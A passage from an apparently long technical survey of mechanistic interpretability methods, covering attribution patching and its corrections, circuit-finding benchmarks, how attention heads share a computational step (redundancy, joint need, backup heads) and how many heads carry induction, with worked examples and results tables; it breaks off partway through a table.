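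Exact patching of the steering head lowers $p$ from 0.998 to 0.5 and the logit difference from 4.98 to 0. The gradient of the logit difference at the clean point is $10p(1-p) = 0.0247$ per unit of $s$. Multiplying this by the change in $s$ of −6 gives an estimated effect of −0.15.

| Method | Effect of patching the steering head |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −4.98 |
| Gradient at the clean point | −0.15 |
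| Gradient at the corrupted point | −15.00 |
| Gradient and curvature at the clean point | −0.59 |
| Average of gradients at five points in between | −4.98 |

A third head that directly adds half a point to Mary's logit would get an accurate estimate of −0.50 and rank above the steering head, whose actual effect is ten times as large. Starting from the corrupted sentence instead overstates that effect threefold, because the softmax is steepest there.

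### Correcting the estimates

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\*, a version of attribution patching, to address this problem and one other. For queries and keys, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, the recomputed weight on "Mary" would fall by 0.498 and the weight on "John" would rise by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 2.49 points, so the estimate for the copying head's query is −4.98, which is correct. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

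The correction applies only to the query. The estimate for the steering head's output still relies on the gradient through the flat softmax, so it stays at −0.15. But a researcher can see from the corrected score that the query matters, and then use path patching to find the head that supplies it.

The second problem is that a head's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. A head may raise the score directly by 1.00 and lower it by 0.90 through later heads, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate drops to 0.01. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that causes the cancellation reveals the direct effect. Heads that share a step are especially prone to this error, because when a later head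 compensates for an earlier one, the earlier head's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. It found the most important components with fewer runs than any other method they tried. The softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement on attention. Blocking layers helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. They recommend using the estimates only to decide the order in which to patch components exactly. The exact patching then reveals heads whose estimates were too high. To check for missed heads, they patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives an upper bound on the largest effect still undiscovered.

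Other corrections account for how the gradient changes between the two inputs. Zhang and Wang add a term for curvature, which reduced the error on IOI in GPT-2 from 18% to 12%. If the patch is large, a single curvature term can make the error much larger, as on IOI in Pythia-410M, where it rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 3% in GPT-2 and 18% in Pythia-410M. On factual recall in Llama, the error was still 49% with five steps.

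In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that attribution patching's estimate for a given component tends to be wrong in the same direction on different prompts, so exact patching on a few prompts can correct the estimates on the others. For the attention heads of two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this removed 75% to 79% of the error in the estimated average effects on factual completion.

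### From heads to connections

Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to connections (called edges) between components. The estimate for the edge from $u$ to $v$ multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input:

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \big(u(x') - u(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}\bigg|_{x}$$

"Direct" has a narrower meaning here than in path patching because MLPs are components with their own edges. A route from one head to another through an MLP therefore counts as two edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when counted this way, and Zhang and Wang scored all of them on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU.

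Edges are more useful than scores for single heads when deciding whether two heads work in parallel. Two heads that send output to the same later component may share a step, while an edge from one to the other suggests they work in sequence.

Integrated gradients, a more accurate variant, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs instead of using a single gradient. In the steering-head example, five points were enough to recover the true effect. EAP-IG-inputs moves the input embeddings step by step from one input to the other, while EAP-IG-activations moves the internal activations and has to repeat the process for each layer.

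### How the methods do on benchmarks

*MIB* tests these methods by building circuits from their scores. It keeps the highest-scoring edges, from 0.1% of the total upwards, gives everything else its activations from a counterfactual input, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. With $m$ as the logit difference, faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

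so 1 means that the circuit matches the model. Two summary scores follow from the curve of $f$ against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the components that oppose the right answer may outperform the model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7.

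EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both measures when the benchmark appeared in 2025. Later that year, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits to a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Mondorf and colleagues combined several methods' scores. Nikankin and colleagues discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, and controlled the share of edges with positive scores. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. The table shows the results on IOI.

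| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen 2.5-0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen 2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Combined scores (Mondorf) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Sign-stable edges (Nikankin) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
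| Whole paths (Brunello) | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

The low scores for whole components partly reflect the scoring rules, which count including a head as including all its outgoing edges. The results for exact patching are more surprising. It came first on GPT-2 by CMD but did poorly on Qwen, where the gradient estimates meant to approximate it did better. *MIB* suggests two reasons: the exact method was so slow that it ran on fewer examples, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges at once.

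The ranking of methods has changed little since. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still ranks EAP-IG-inputs best on average, and cites evidence that gradient-based scores vary considerably from input to input. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, reports several measures of quality because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

A good benchmark result is also weak evidence that a method finds every head involved in a step, because a circuit can be faithful while including only one input to each OR gate. A method that builds good circuits also doesn't necessarily rank heads accurately. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a gradient method aimed at circuit faithfulness, and its estimates for individual heads were worse than those from plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

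### What a ranking leaves open

Suppose that the logit difference is 6 in the intact model and that removing either of two heads lowers it to 4. Both heads get a score of 2. That is compatible with three quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Intact | Either head removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Partly redundant | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Jointly needed | 6 | 4 | 4 |

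When two heads are redundant, each partly compensates for the loss of the other, so removing the second does more harm than removing the first. Even exact scores for single heads cannot show whether two heads are redundant.

Attribution patching has no way to represent the difference at all. Its estimate for a group of heads is the sum of the separate estimates, as if every group were additive. To second order, patching heads $i$ and $j$ together has the effect

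$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \Delta_i + \Delta_j + \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the separate effects, $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ are the changes to the two heads' outputs, and $H_{ij}$ describes how the gradient for one head changes as the other's output changes. The last term is the interaction. Zhang and Wang leave it out of their correction, because it does not affect the ranking of single components and measuring it for every pair would be too expensive. The random-group check in AtP\* also works on the assumption that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions could make its bound unreliable.

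Averaging across prompts can hide another form of sharing. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to a particular name. If several heads each handle different names, each may be essential on prompts with those names but have a small average effect. Ranking heads on individual prompts would reveal them.

A dormant backup head scores near zero by all these methods. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only when they removed the three name movers and ran path patching again.

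## Testing heads one at a time, alone and in groups

Researchers remove heads individually and in combination to learn how they share a step. For two candidate heads, four measurements are enough to distinguish most arrangements.

### Two heads, four scores

Let $F(S)$ be the logit difference that remains when researchers ablate every candidate head outside the set $S$ and leave the rest of the model alone. In this invented example, heads A and B are together worth 4 points:

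| Arrangement | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Loss without A | Loss without B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works alone | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Joint need | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | +4 |

The remove-one test ablates a single head and compares the score with the one obtained when both heads are intact. If the heads are redundant, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant. The keep-one test ablates every candidate except one and compares the score with the one obtained when all are ablated. It misleads when the operation requires both heads, because keeping only one doesn't improve the score. Together, the two tests distinguish all four rows.

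The last column combines the four scores into one number, the interaction:

$$I = F(\text{both}) - F(\text{A only}) - F(\text{B only}) + F(\text{neither})$$

The interaction between heads A and B is what A adds to the score when B is active, minus what A adds when B is missing. It is zero if A's contribution doesn't depend on B, negative if B can replace A, and positive if A needs B. Real pairs can fall between these cases. If the score is 0 with neither head active, 4 with either one alone and 6 with both, the interaction is −2, so the heads are partly redundant.

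The redundant row covers both live redundancy and dormant backup. In the live case, A and B might each write 4 points towards the answer while a later head subtracts 4 whenever it receives both. In the dormant case, B writes nothing while A is active and 4 points once A is removed. Both cases produce the same four scores, but B's direct effect in the intact model is 4 in the live case and 0 in the dormant one, so researchers need path patching to tell them apart. Even that can fail if an MLP or the final normalisation, rather than a later head, cancels the surplus. Path patching recomputes those parts, so B's direct effect would be near zero in the live case too, and researchers would have to look at what B itself writes.

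Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup head and a head that does nothing can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. The two differ only after researchers remove the head that the backup replaces.

### Which sign means redundancy

Many studies report losses instead of scores. If $D$ is the loss from removing a head or a pair, then

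$$D_{AB} - D_A - D_B = -I$$

Removing redundant heads together therefore causes a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses (4 compared with 0 in the table), while removing heads that depend on each other causes a smaller loss than that sum (4 compared with 8).

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, treats a joint loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses as redundancy, whereas the four-score example treats it as a sign of joint need. The study's clearest case is AlphaMed-8B, where the loss from removing attention heads and selected MLP components together was 1.806 smaller than the sum of the losses from removing each group separately.

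The confusion may come from thinking of redundancy as overlap. If two heads can both supply the same thing, adding their keep-one scores counts it twice, so the pair achieves less than the sum. But removing both heads has a larger effect than the sum of the single removals, because the model loses the shared part only when both are gone, so neither single removal counts it.

A joint loss below the sum can often be explained more simply by the components working in sequence. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), removing an early component also deprives later ones of part of their input, so removing a later one as well lowers performance less than it otherwise would. The study measured this among the early MLPs of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year. Most pairs behaved as if they worked in sequence, but MLP 1 and MLP 2 each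 partly compensated for the other. Removing the first lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and removing the second by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum.

The joint loss can also fall short of the sum because a model can lose only so much. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed five induction heads, then the rest of the larger community of heads they belong to, then the whole community. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the two partial losses added up to much more than the loss from removing the whole community, and the study concludes that the parts overlap. But if removing either part destroys most of a behaviour, removing both can add little to the loss.

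The interaction between heads is also meaningful only on a scale where independent contributions add up. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, removed heads in pairs and in groups of six and ten, then compared the resulting KL divergence with the sum of the single-head values. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If removing either of two heads shifts the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, and the shifts add, removing both produces four times the KL divergence of removing one, or twice the sum of the single-head values. The heads would look redundant even though neither compensates for the other.

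Dividing the interaction by the expected loss also inflates the ratio when that loss is small. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, the largest ratio in the comparison, 0.678, came from an interaction of only 0.122 because the expected loss was 0.180. The study therefore bases its conclusion about AlphaMed-8B on the undivided interaction, which it notes is a single, unreplicated measurement.

### Larger groups

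A set of $n$ heads has $2^n$ subsets to score. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the IOI circuit on five samples of prompts. The circuit's full 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

Testing every pair is affordable, but pairs can miss redundancy altogether. Suppose that each of three heads is enough by itself. Removing any one of them costs nothing, and neither does removing any two. The loss appears only when all three are gone. Gong and colleagues express the effect of removing a set $T$ as a sum over all the combinations inside it:

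$$D(T) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq T} J(R)$$

Here $J(R)$ is the part of the loss from removing the combination $R$ that no smaller combination accounts for. For two heads, $J$ is the interaction with its sign reversed. For the three redundant heads, $J$ is zero for every single head and every pair, and the entire loss of 4 belongs to the triple. Instead of computing each term separately, Gong and colleagues measure how much each head's effect grows once a known set of heads is removed.

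### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria to test whether a proposed circuit $C$ within a model $M$ contains enough heads, all the relevant heads, and no superfluous ones. They write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and $C \setminus K$ for the circuit without the components in $K$.

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
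- Completeness: the circuit and the model still perform alike after the same removals. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
- Minimality: every component $v$ matters in some situation. For each one there is a set $K$ of other circuit components such that removing $v$ after $K$ changes the score a lot, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

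Their example is a model that runs two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and succeeds if either chain works. This is the redundant row of the table, with a chain in place of each head. $C_1$ alone is faithful because it scores 4, the same as the model, but it isn't complete. If $K$ is all of $C_1$, removing $K$ from both leaves the circuit with nothing and a score of 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 4.

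The circuit that contains both chains is complete and minimal. If $v$ is a component of $C_1$ and $K$ is the whole of $C_2$, then removing $v$ after removing $K$ lowers the score from 4 to 0. If the minimality test didn't allow $K$ to be removed first, every component of both chains would fail, because removing any one of them from the intact circuit does not change the score.

### Searching the subsets

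Completeness has to hold for every subset of a circuit's heads, so nobody can fully verify it for a circuit of 26 heads. Wang and colleagues looked for counterexamples among random subsets, whole classes of heads with the same function, and subsets found by greedy search.

Random subsets are easy to generate, but they rarely isolate particular heads. If each head has an even chance of being in the subset, three given heads are all included one time in eight, along with about half of the other heads. Removing a whole class of heads tests redundancy within that class much more precisely, and it takes one experiment per class. However, this method requires the heads to be sorted correctly, and it cannot reveal redundancy between heads of different classes.

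Greedy search builds the set one head at a time, each time adding the head that most increases the gap between circuit and model. For 26 heads, this takes at most 351 evaluations. A search that measured only the damage to the model could get stuck at the start, because removing one of two redundant heads has no effect. Comparing the model with a circuit avoids this when the circuit contains only one of the two, since removing that head damages the circuit but not the model. In the IOI circuit, greedy search found large gaps that the random and class-wise tests had missed.

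Chen and colleagues use a version of completeness that takes less computation because it needs only one removal. Researchers remove the entire circuit from the model and check that the model can no longer do the task. If the circuit lacks one of two redundant chains (an OR gate), the model can still do the task, so the circuit fails the test. But if a step needs two inputs (an AND gate), removing either one stops it, so a circuit that contains only one of them passes. Faithfulness has the opposite weakness, since it requires every input to an AND gate but only one input to an OR gate. A circuit that passes both tests is therefore more trustworthy than one that passes only one.

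Chen and colleagues also propose a way to sort a circuit's connections into gates without testing combinations of them. They search for the circuit twice, once by corrupting clean runs and once by restoring corrupted ones. Connections that appear only in the first search belong to AND gates, those that appear only in the second belong to OR gates, and those that appear in both have additive effects. The sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict. If one keeps more connections than the other, some additive connections are misclassified as belonging to AND or OR gates.

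The search method also matters. Chen and colleagues conclude that when a search corrupts clean runs, removing connections one at a time still finds part of each OR gate, while gradient estimates miss the gate entirely.

Large groups also need large control groups, and a model may not have enough heads for that. In Pythia-2.8B, the community of heads that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed had 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. No non-overlapping set had the same number of heads in each layer, so the control set shared 222 heads with the community. Removing the control set destroyed 90.5% of the measured effect, so the comparison can hardly show that the community is special.

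### Flipped answers in vision-language models

Removing heads one at a time gave very different results from removing them as a group in two models that answer questions about images. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five such models pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. They analysed only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, 212 for Qwen-VL 7B and 121 for PaliGemma 3B.

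To find candidate heads, they patched each head's output at the last position from each question's run into the other's. They selected the heads whose patched outputs moved the answer unusually far towards the source run's answer. Then they zero-ablated these heads, first one at a time and then all together, and counted how often the answer to the second question flipped from the usual colour to the one in the picture.

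| Model | Selected heads | Answers flipped by removing all (%) | Answers flipped by removing the leading head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4 | 9.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7 | 18.1 |

Removing the same groups of heads changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the colour in the picture, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The procedure also selected mostly the same heads on a second set of images with other kinds of conflict, such as a cube-shaped watermelon. It found 19 of the 21 heads again in Qwen-VL 7B and 7 of the 8 in PaliGemma 3B.

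In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when all 21 heads were removed did not flip when only one was removed, no matter which one. Removing heads only one at a time would have missed most of the effect. PaliGemma 3B relies much more on one head, in layer 15, which alone accounted for 60.3% of the group effect.

The flip rates don't establish that the models differ in redundancy, which is how Lietzow and colleagues describe the difference. Like accuracy, flip rates can make additive heads look redundant, because an answer flips only when the usual colour loses its entire lead. Removing single heads reduced that lead by between 0.2 and 1.7 points, so the heads do contribute in the intact model. Distinguishing additive sharing from redundancy would require comparing the sum of these single reductions with the reduction from removing the whole group.

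The groups also contain heads that do different things. Lietzow and colleagues found that a few late heads write the answer, while many earlier ones affect it without writing it. The strong head in PaliGemma 3B is in the earliest layer of its group, so the other seven may depend on it. Its 60.3% could include much of what those heads contribute, and it doesn't measure how a single step is divided.

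### A circuit that needed both tests

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) reports keep-one and remove-one tests that each succeeded on a part of the circuit. The model is a small transformer with an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each half has two layers with eight heads per type of attention. A prompt might give A = red, D = pink and "A S D" = pink red. The model must work out that S swaps its neighbours, then apply S to other symbols. It answered 98% of new problems correctly.

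One decoder head does most of the last step of the computation, attending to a token of the colour that comes next and copying it. To find out which earlier heads determine where this output head attends, Tang and colleagues scored each experiment by how often the output head attended to the right colour, instead of by the model's final answer. This score tests only one step, so compensation elsewhere in the model cannot affect the result.

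To test the output head's keys, the researchers froze the queries and replaced every direct input to the keys with its average, except the input from one encoder head. This keep-one test was enough to identify two heads that work in sequence. The first marks each symbol with its place in the question, and the second passes that mark on to the symbol's colour.

The same test failed for the queries, because several heads each supplied part of the information. In "A S D" = pink red, the model has to record that pink comes from the symbol to the right of S. One encoder head supplies the position of D and another supplies the position of S, and the model needs both to tell which side of S the symbol is on. When the researchers instead removed heads one at a time, these two stood out.

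Further ablations fit the joint-need row of the table. With only these two encoder heads active, the relative position could still be read from the activations of the decoder head that receives it. Removing either encoder head disrupted this information. Both heads are necessary because each performs a different part of the step.

Tang and colleagues warn that a keep-one test can fail in this way whenever heads are sufficient only as a group. A successful keep-one test also doesn't show that the head is the only one that can do the job. In the key pathway, the researchers erased the position information by ablating each main head together with another that behaves similarly, so those experiments don't show that either main head was necessary by itself. They also redirected the output head's attention but could not completely control the model's answers, which they attribute to several heads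 filling similar roles.

### Sixteen heads in a jet tagger

Particle colliders produce jets, narrow sprays of particles, and physicists use neural networks to recognise which jets come from a top quark. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer for this task five times with different random seeds. They zero-ablated each of the 16 heads in its four main attention layers and measured the fall in the logit difference on 5,000 top-quark jets. Averaged over the five seeds, 12 of the 16 heads had a statistically significant effect. Removing head 1 in layer 0 had the largest effect, lowering the logit difference by 1.49, and removing head 3 in layer 1 lowered it by 1.47.

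The same heads ranked as most important in all five runs, which Rai and Ganguly take as evidence that the circuit reflects the task and not the random starting point. This agreement is surprising because heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so independent runs should not consistently give the same role to the head with the same number. If the most important of the four first-layer heads were random in each run, all five runs would agree once in 256 times. The runs may have had more in common than their different seeds suggest, such as their initial weights. Because head numbers are arbitrary, comparing heads across training runs requires matching them by what they do.

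Far fewer than 12 heads were enough to keep the classifier working. When Rai and Ganguly kept the six most important heads and masked the other ten, the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet, fell from 0.979 to 0.953. The strongest head alone gave 0.868, which they report as 88.6% of full performance. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the head retains about 77% of full performance. Some of that may come from the MLPs and the final attention layers, which remained active.

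The two counts differ partly because they rest on different scores. Removing a head can change the logit difference on every top-quark jet without changing how those jets rank against the background, which leaves the AUC unchanged. Other sets of six heads also perform at least as well as the proposed circuit. This was true of 8 out of 200 random sets, and if that proportion holds for all 8,008 possible sets, it would be true of about 320.

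Rai and Ganguly also added the six heads one at a time. The fifth, head 3 in layer 1, raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, more than any of the three before it. They infer that this head works only once the earlier ones are in place. A single order cannot establish that, because the head might have helped just as much if added second.

Finally, Rai and Ganguly removed the six heads in pairs. In every pair from the same layer, the joint loss was far below the sum of the separate losses. They interpreted this as redundancy, but it indicates that the heads are needed together. The numbers also look wrong. The single-head losses in the last column can be worked out from the sums they report for the different pairs.

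| Pair in the same layer | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Loss from the weaker head alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, heads 1 and 2 | 2.244 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Layer 1, heads 0 and 3 | 2.236 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Layer 1, heads 1 and 3 | 2.136 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| Layer 1, heads 0 and 1 | 1.375 | 0.638 | 0.638 |

In all four cases, removing both heads reduced performance exactly as much as removing only the weaker one. The most likely explanation is a programming error that switched off just one head whenever both were in the same layer, in which case the experiment did not test these pairs.

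The pairs from different layers don't show this pattern. Removing the strongest head together with one from a later layer had an effect 0.31 to 0.44 smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The effects of the other pairs were close to additive. The strongest head feeds the later ones, and removing two heads in a chain would produce this kind of shortfall.

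## How many heads carry induction

A previous-token head performs the first step of induction, and an induction head performs the second. Many trained models have several heads that fit the description of an induction head. Reported counts range from one head in some two-layer models to eleven in two larger ones, partly because researchers identify and remove the heads in different ways.

### The first ablations

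Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads in small transformers, at many points in training, to test whether induction heads account for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. Once induction heads have formed, the loss at the 500th token is about 0.4 lower than at the 50th, which corresponds to giving the right token roughly 1.5 times the probability. They recorded how much removing each head changed this difference.

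In the models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads even increased the measured in-context learning, though this doesn't mean the model improved. Some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of the language and from the earlier text. If an ablation damages that general knowledge, the earlier text improves the model's predictions of those tokens by more.

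These ablations kept the intact model's attention patterns, so they measure only the effect of what a head writes. The results therefore concern the second step of induction and provide little evidence about how many heads carry out the first.

Freezing the attention patterns also makes each head's action linear. In a model without MLPs, the logits are then a sum of terms, and removing a head subtracts every term that includes it. The effects of two heads in the same layer add up, except for the rescaling by layer normalisation. That rescaling can still hide a head's importance if another head does something similar.

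Olsson and colleagues warn that the effects of removing heads are no longer additive once a model has MLPs. Removing a head can shift a neuron's input so far that the neuron stops working properly, even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP may also rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing one has little effect. They therefore consider the ablations strong evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but only suggestive evidence in small models with MLPs. In one six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The computation required grows faster than model size because larger models also have more heads to test.

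In a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' results, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that two-layer attention-only transformers often had just one previous-token head and one induction head. His team replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss from ablating the head this avoided. The figure was 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple match-and-copy pattern recovered about 65%, and allowing for two-token matches added another 10%. So even where one head carries induction, the simple match-and-copy rule does not fully explain what that head contributes.

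### Eight heads in one layer

Singh and colleagues examined why a model would have several induction heads if one can do the job. Their two-layer network labels a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples. There are five possible labels, so guessing among all of them gives 20% accuracy, and guessing between the two in the prompt gives 50%. During training, the network's accuracy stayed near 50% for a while, then improved abruptly as induction heads formed.

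In this study, a head's induction strength was its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the other label. All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Head 3 formed first and became the strongest.

The keep-one test separated the heads much better than removing them one at a time. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, Head 2 alone 75%, and one of the weaker heads about 65%. The network gets 50% by picking either label, so Head 2 alone provides half of the possible improvement over that baseline and the weaker head about 30%. Across five networks with different starting weights, heads with greater induction strength also did better alone.

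Head 3 alone reached about the same accuracy as the other seven second-layer heads together, so either set is nearly sufficient for the task.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the weaker heads correct Head 3's mistakes. On its own, Head 3 gave the wrong answer on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. If another head had specialised in those sequences, it should be more accurate on them than on the rest. One weaker head was 65% accurate overall but only 56% accurate on those sequences, so the sequences seem harder for the other heads too.

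The heads differed somewhat in which labels they copied well. When Singh and colleagues forced Head 3 to attend only to the correct label, its errors dropped to 58, so nearly all its original errors came from attending to the wrong place. The remaining errors fell disproportionately on two of the five labels, which two other heads copied almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues consider the overall evidence for specialisation mixed. The heads perform largely the same operation, perhaps with slight specialisation by label.

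### What the extra heads do during training

The network could learn the task with any single second-layer head, but more slowly than with all eight. When Singh and colleagues trained it with Head 3 and one other head, it learned almost as fast as with all eight, so most of the speedup came from adding a second head.

The heads also seem to affect one another's development. In the full network, Head 1 was the second to form, but it was the third slowest of the eight to learn when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3 may have sped up Head 1's learning.

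To see what a head has to learn, they trained the network with parts of the computation fixed at their ideal values. They found three components that develop together:

- the first layer's copying of the previous token
- the second layer's matching of the current character to the earlier one
- the second layer's copying of the label

Adding more kinds of characters slowed only how quickly the matching was learned, and adding more labels slowed only the copying. One induction head therefore does two separable jobs, and two heads may match equally well but differ in how well they copy.

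### Whether the heads add up

Singh and colleagues describe the induction heads as additive. Their main evidence is that Head 3 and the other seven heads each reach about 98% accuracy. But accuracies this close to 100% fit redundancy just as well.

Loss is more informative than accuracy. For example, Head 3 alone might put the right label's logit 4 points above the wrong one's, and the other seven heads together might do the same. If the contributions add, all eight heads produce a lead of 8 points and a loss of 0.0003. If Head 3 and the other seven are fully redundant, the lead stays at 4 points and the loss at 0.018. Accuracy would be close to 100% in both cases.

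Singh and colleagues plotted the loss as they switched heads on in order of strength. The loss fell with each additional head, whether they began with Head 3 or left it out. They take this as further evidence that the heads are additive.

The loss kept falling steadily after Head 3 was active, so Head 3 doesn't make the other heads superfluous on every sequence. The heads could still be partly redundant. If all eight heads in the example together produced a lead of 6 points instead of 8, the loss would be 0.0025, still well below 0.018.

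A stricter test of additivity would check whether a head adds the same amount to the correct label's lead in logits whichever other heads are active. With two competing labels and a large lead $m$, the loss is approximately $e^{-m}$, so an additive head should always divide the loss by the same factor. But the average loss depends mostly on the hardest sequences, so it would be better to compare the logit difference for each sequence directly. Until someone does this, "additive" is best taken to mean that several heads are active at once and each improves the result.

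### Several previous-token heads feed them

The first step of induction also involves more than one head. Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads in the first layer, Heads 1, 2 and 5. To trace their connections, they activated one second-layer head at a time and ablated first-layer heads. When they ablated the first-layer heads one at a time, only Head 2 appeared important. When they kept only one first-layer head, each of the three was enough to raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above 50%.

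The wiring between the two layers is many-to-many. First-layer Head 2 could serve three induction heads, Head 5 could serve two, and Head 1 could serve one. The best single path, from first-layer Head 2 to second-layer Head 3, reached 90%. Singh and colleagues kept the second layer's value vectors as they were in the intact model, so the 90% doesn't show that these two heads could do the whole task on their own.

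The other five first-layer heads matter for a different reason. Singh and colleagues removed groups of first-layer heads while holding fixed either the second layer's attention patterns or its value vectors. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| First-layer heads removed | Attention patterns fixed | Value vectors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85 | 69.87 |
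| The other five | 34.27 | 99.32 |
| All eight | 55 | 11 |

The previous-token heads mainly determine where the induction heads attend, while the other five heads affect what the induction heads copy. In the standard account of induction, copying in the second layer doesn't depend on heads like these five, because the second layer reads the token directly from the residual stream.

With the patterns fixed, removing all eight heads did less damage than removing only the five. Singh and colleagues suspect that previous-token heads can interfere with the copied content. If so, a head can help one part of induction and harm another, and neither effect would be visible from its total effect on accuracy.

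They also tried to infer the connections between heads from the weights alone, by measuring how strongly each first-layer head's output matrix aligns with each second-layer head's input matrices. This identified the main connections but was much noisier than the ablations.

### Induction in pretrained models

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* extends the question to models trained on ordinary text. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. In each sequence, a pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. The model passes if it ranks B above every other token. The study measures how strongly each head attends from the second A to B, then ablates all heads above a chosen threshold together.

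The table shows results for four models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The last column gives the percentages as numbers of sequences.

| Model (total heads) | Heads removed | Accuracy (%) | Correct out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M (384) | 0 | 3.7 | about 74 |
| | 8 | 0.10 | 2 |
| | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia 1B (128) | 0 | 4.05 | 81 |
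| | 3 | 0.25 | 5 |
| | 6 | 0.05 | 1 |
| | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 1B (256) | 0 | 1.00 | 20 |
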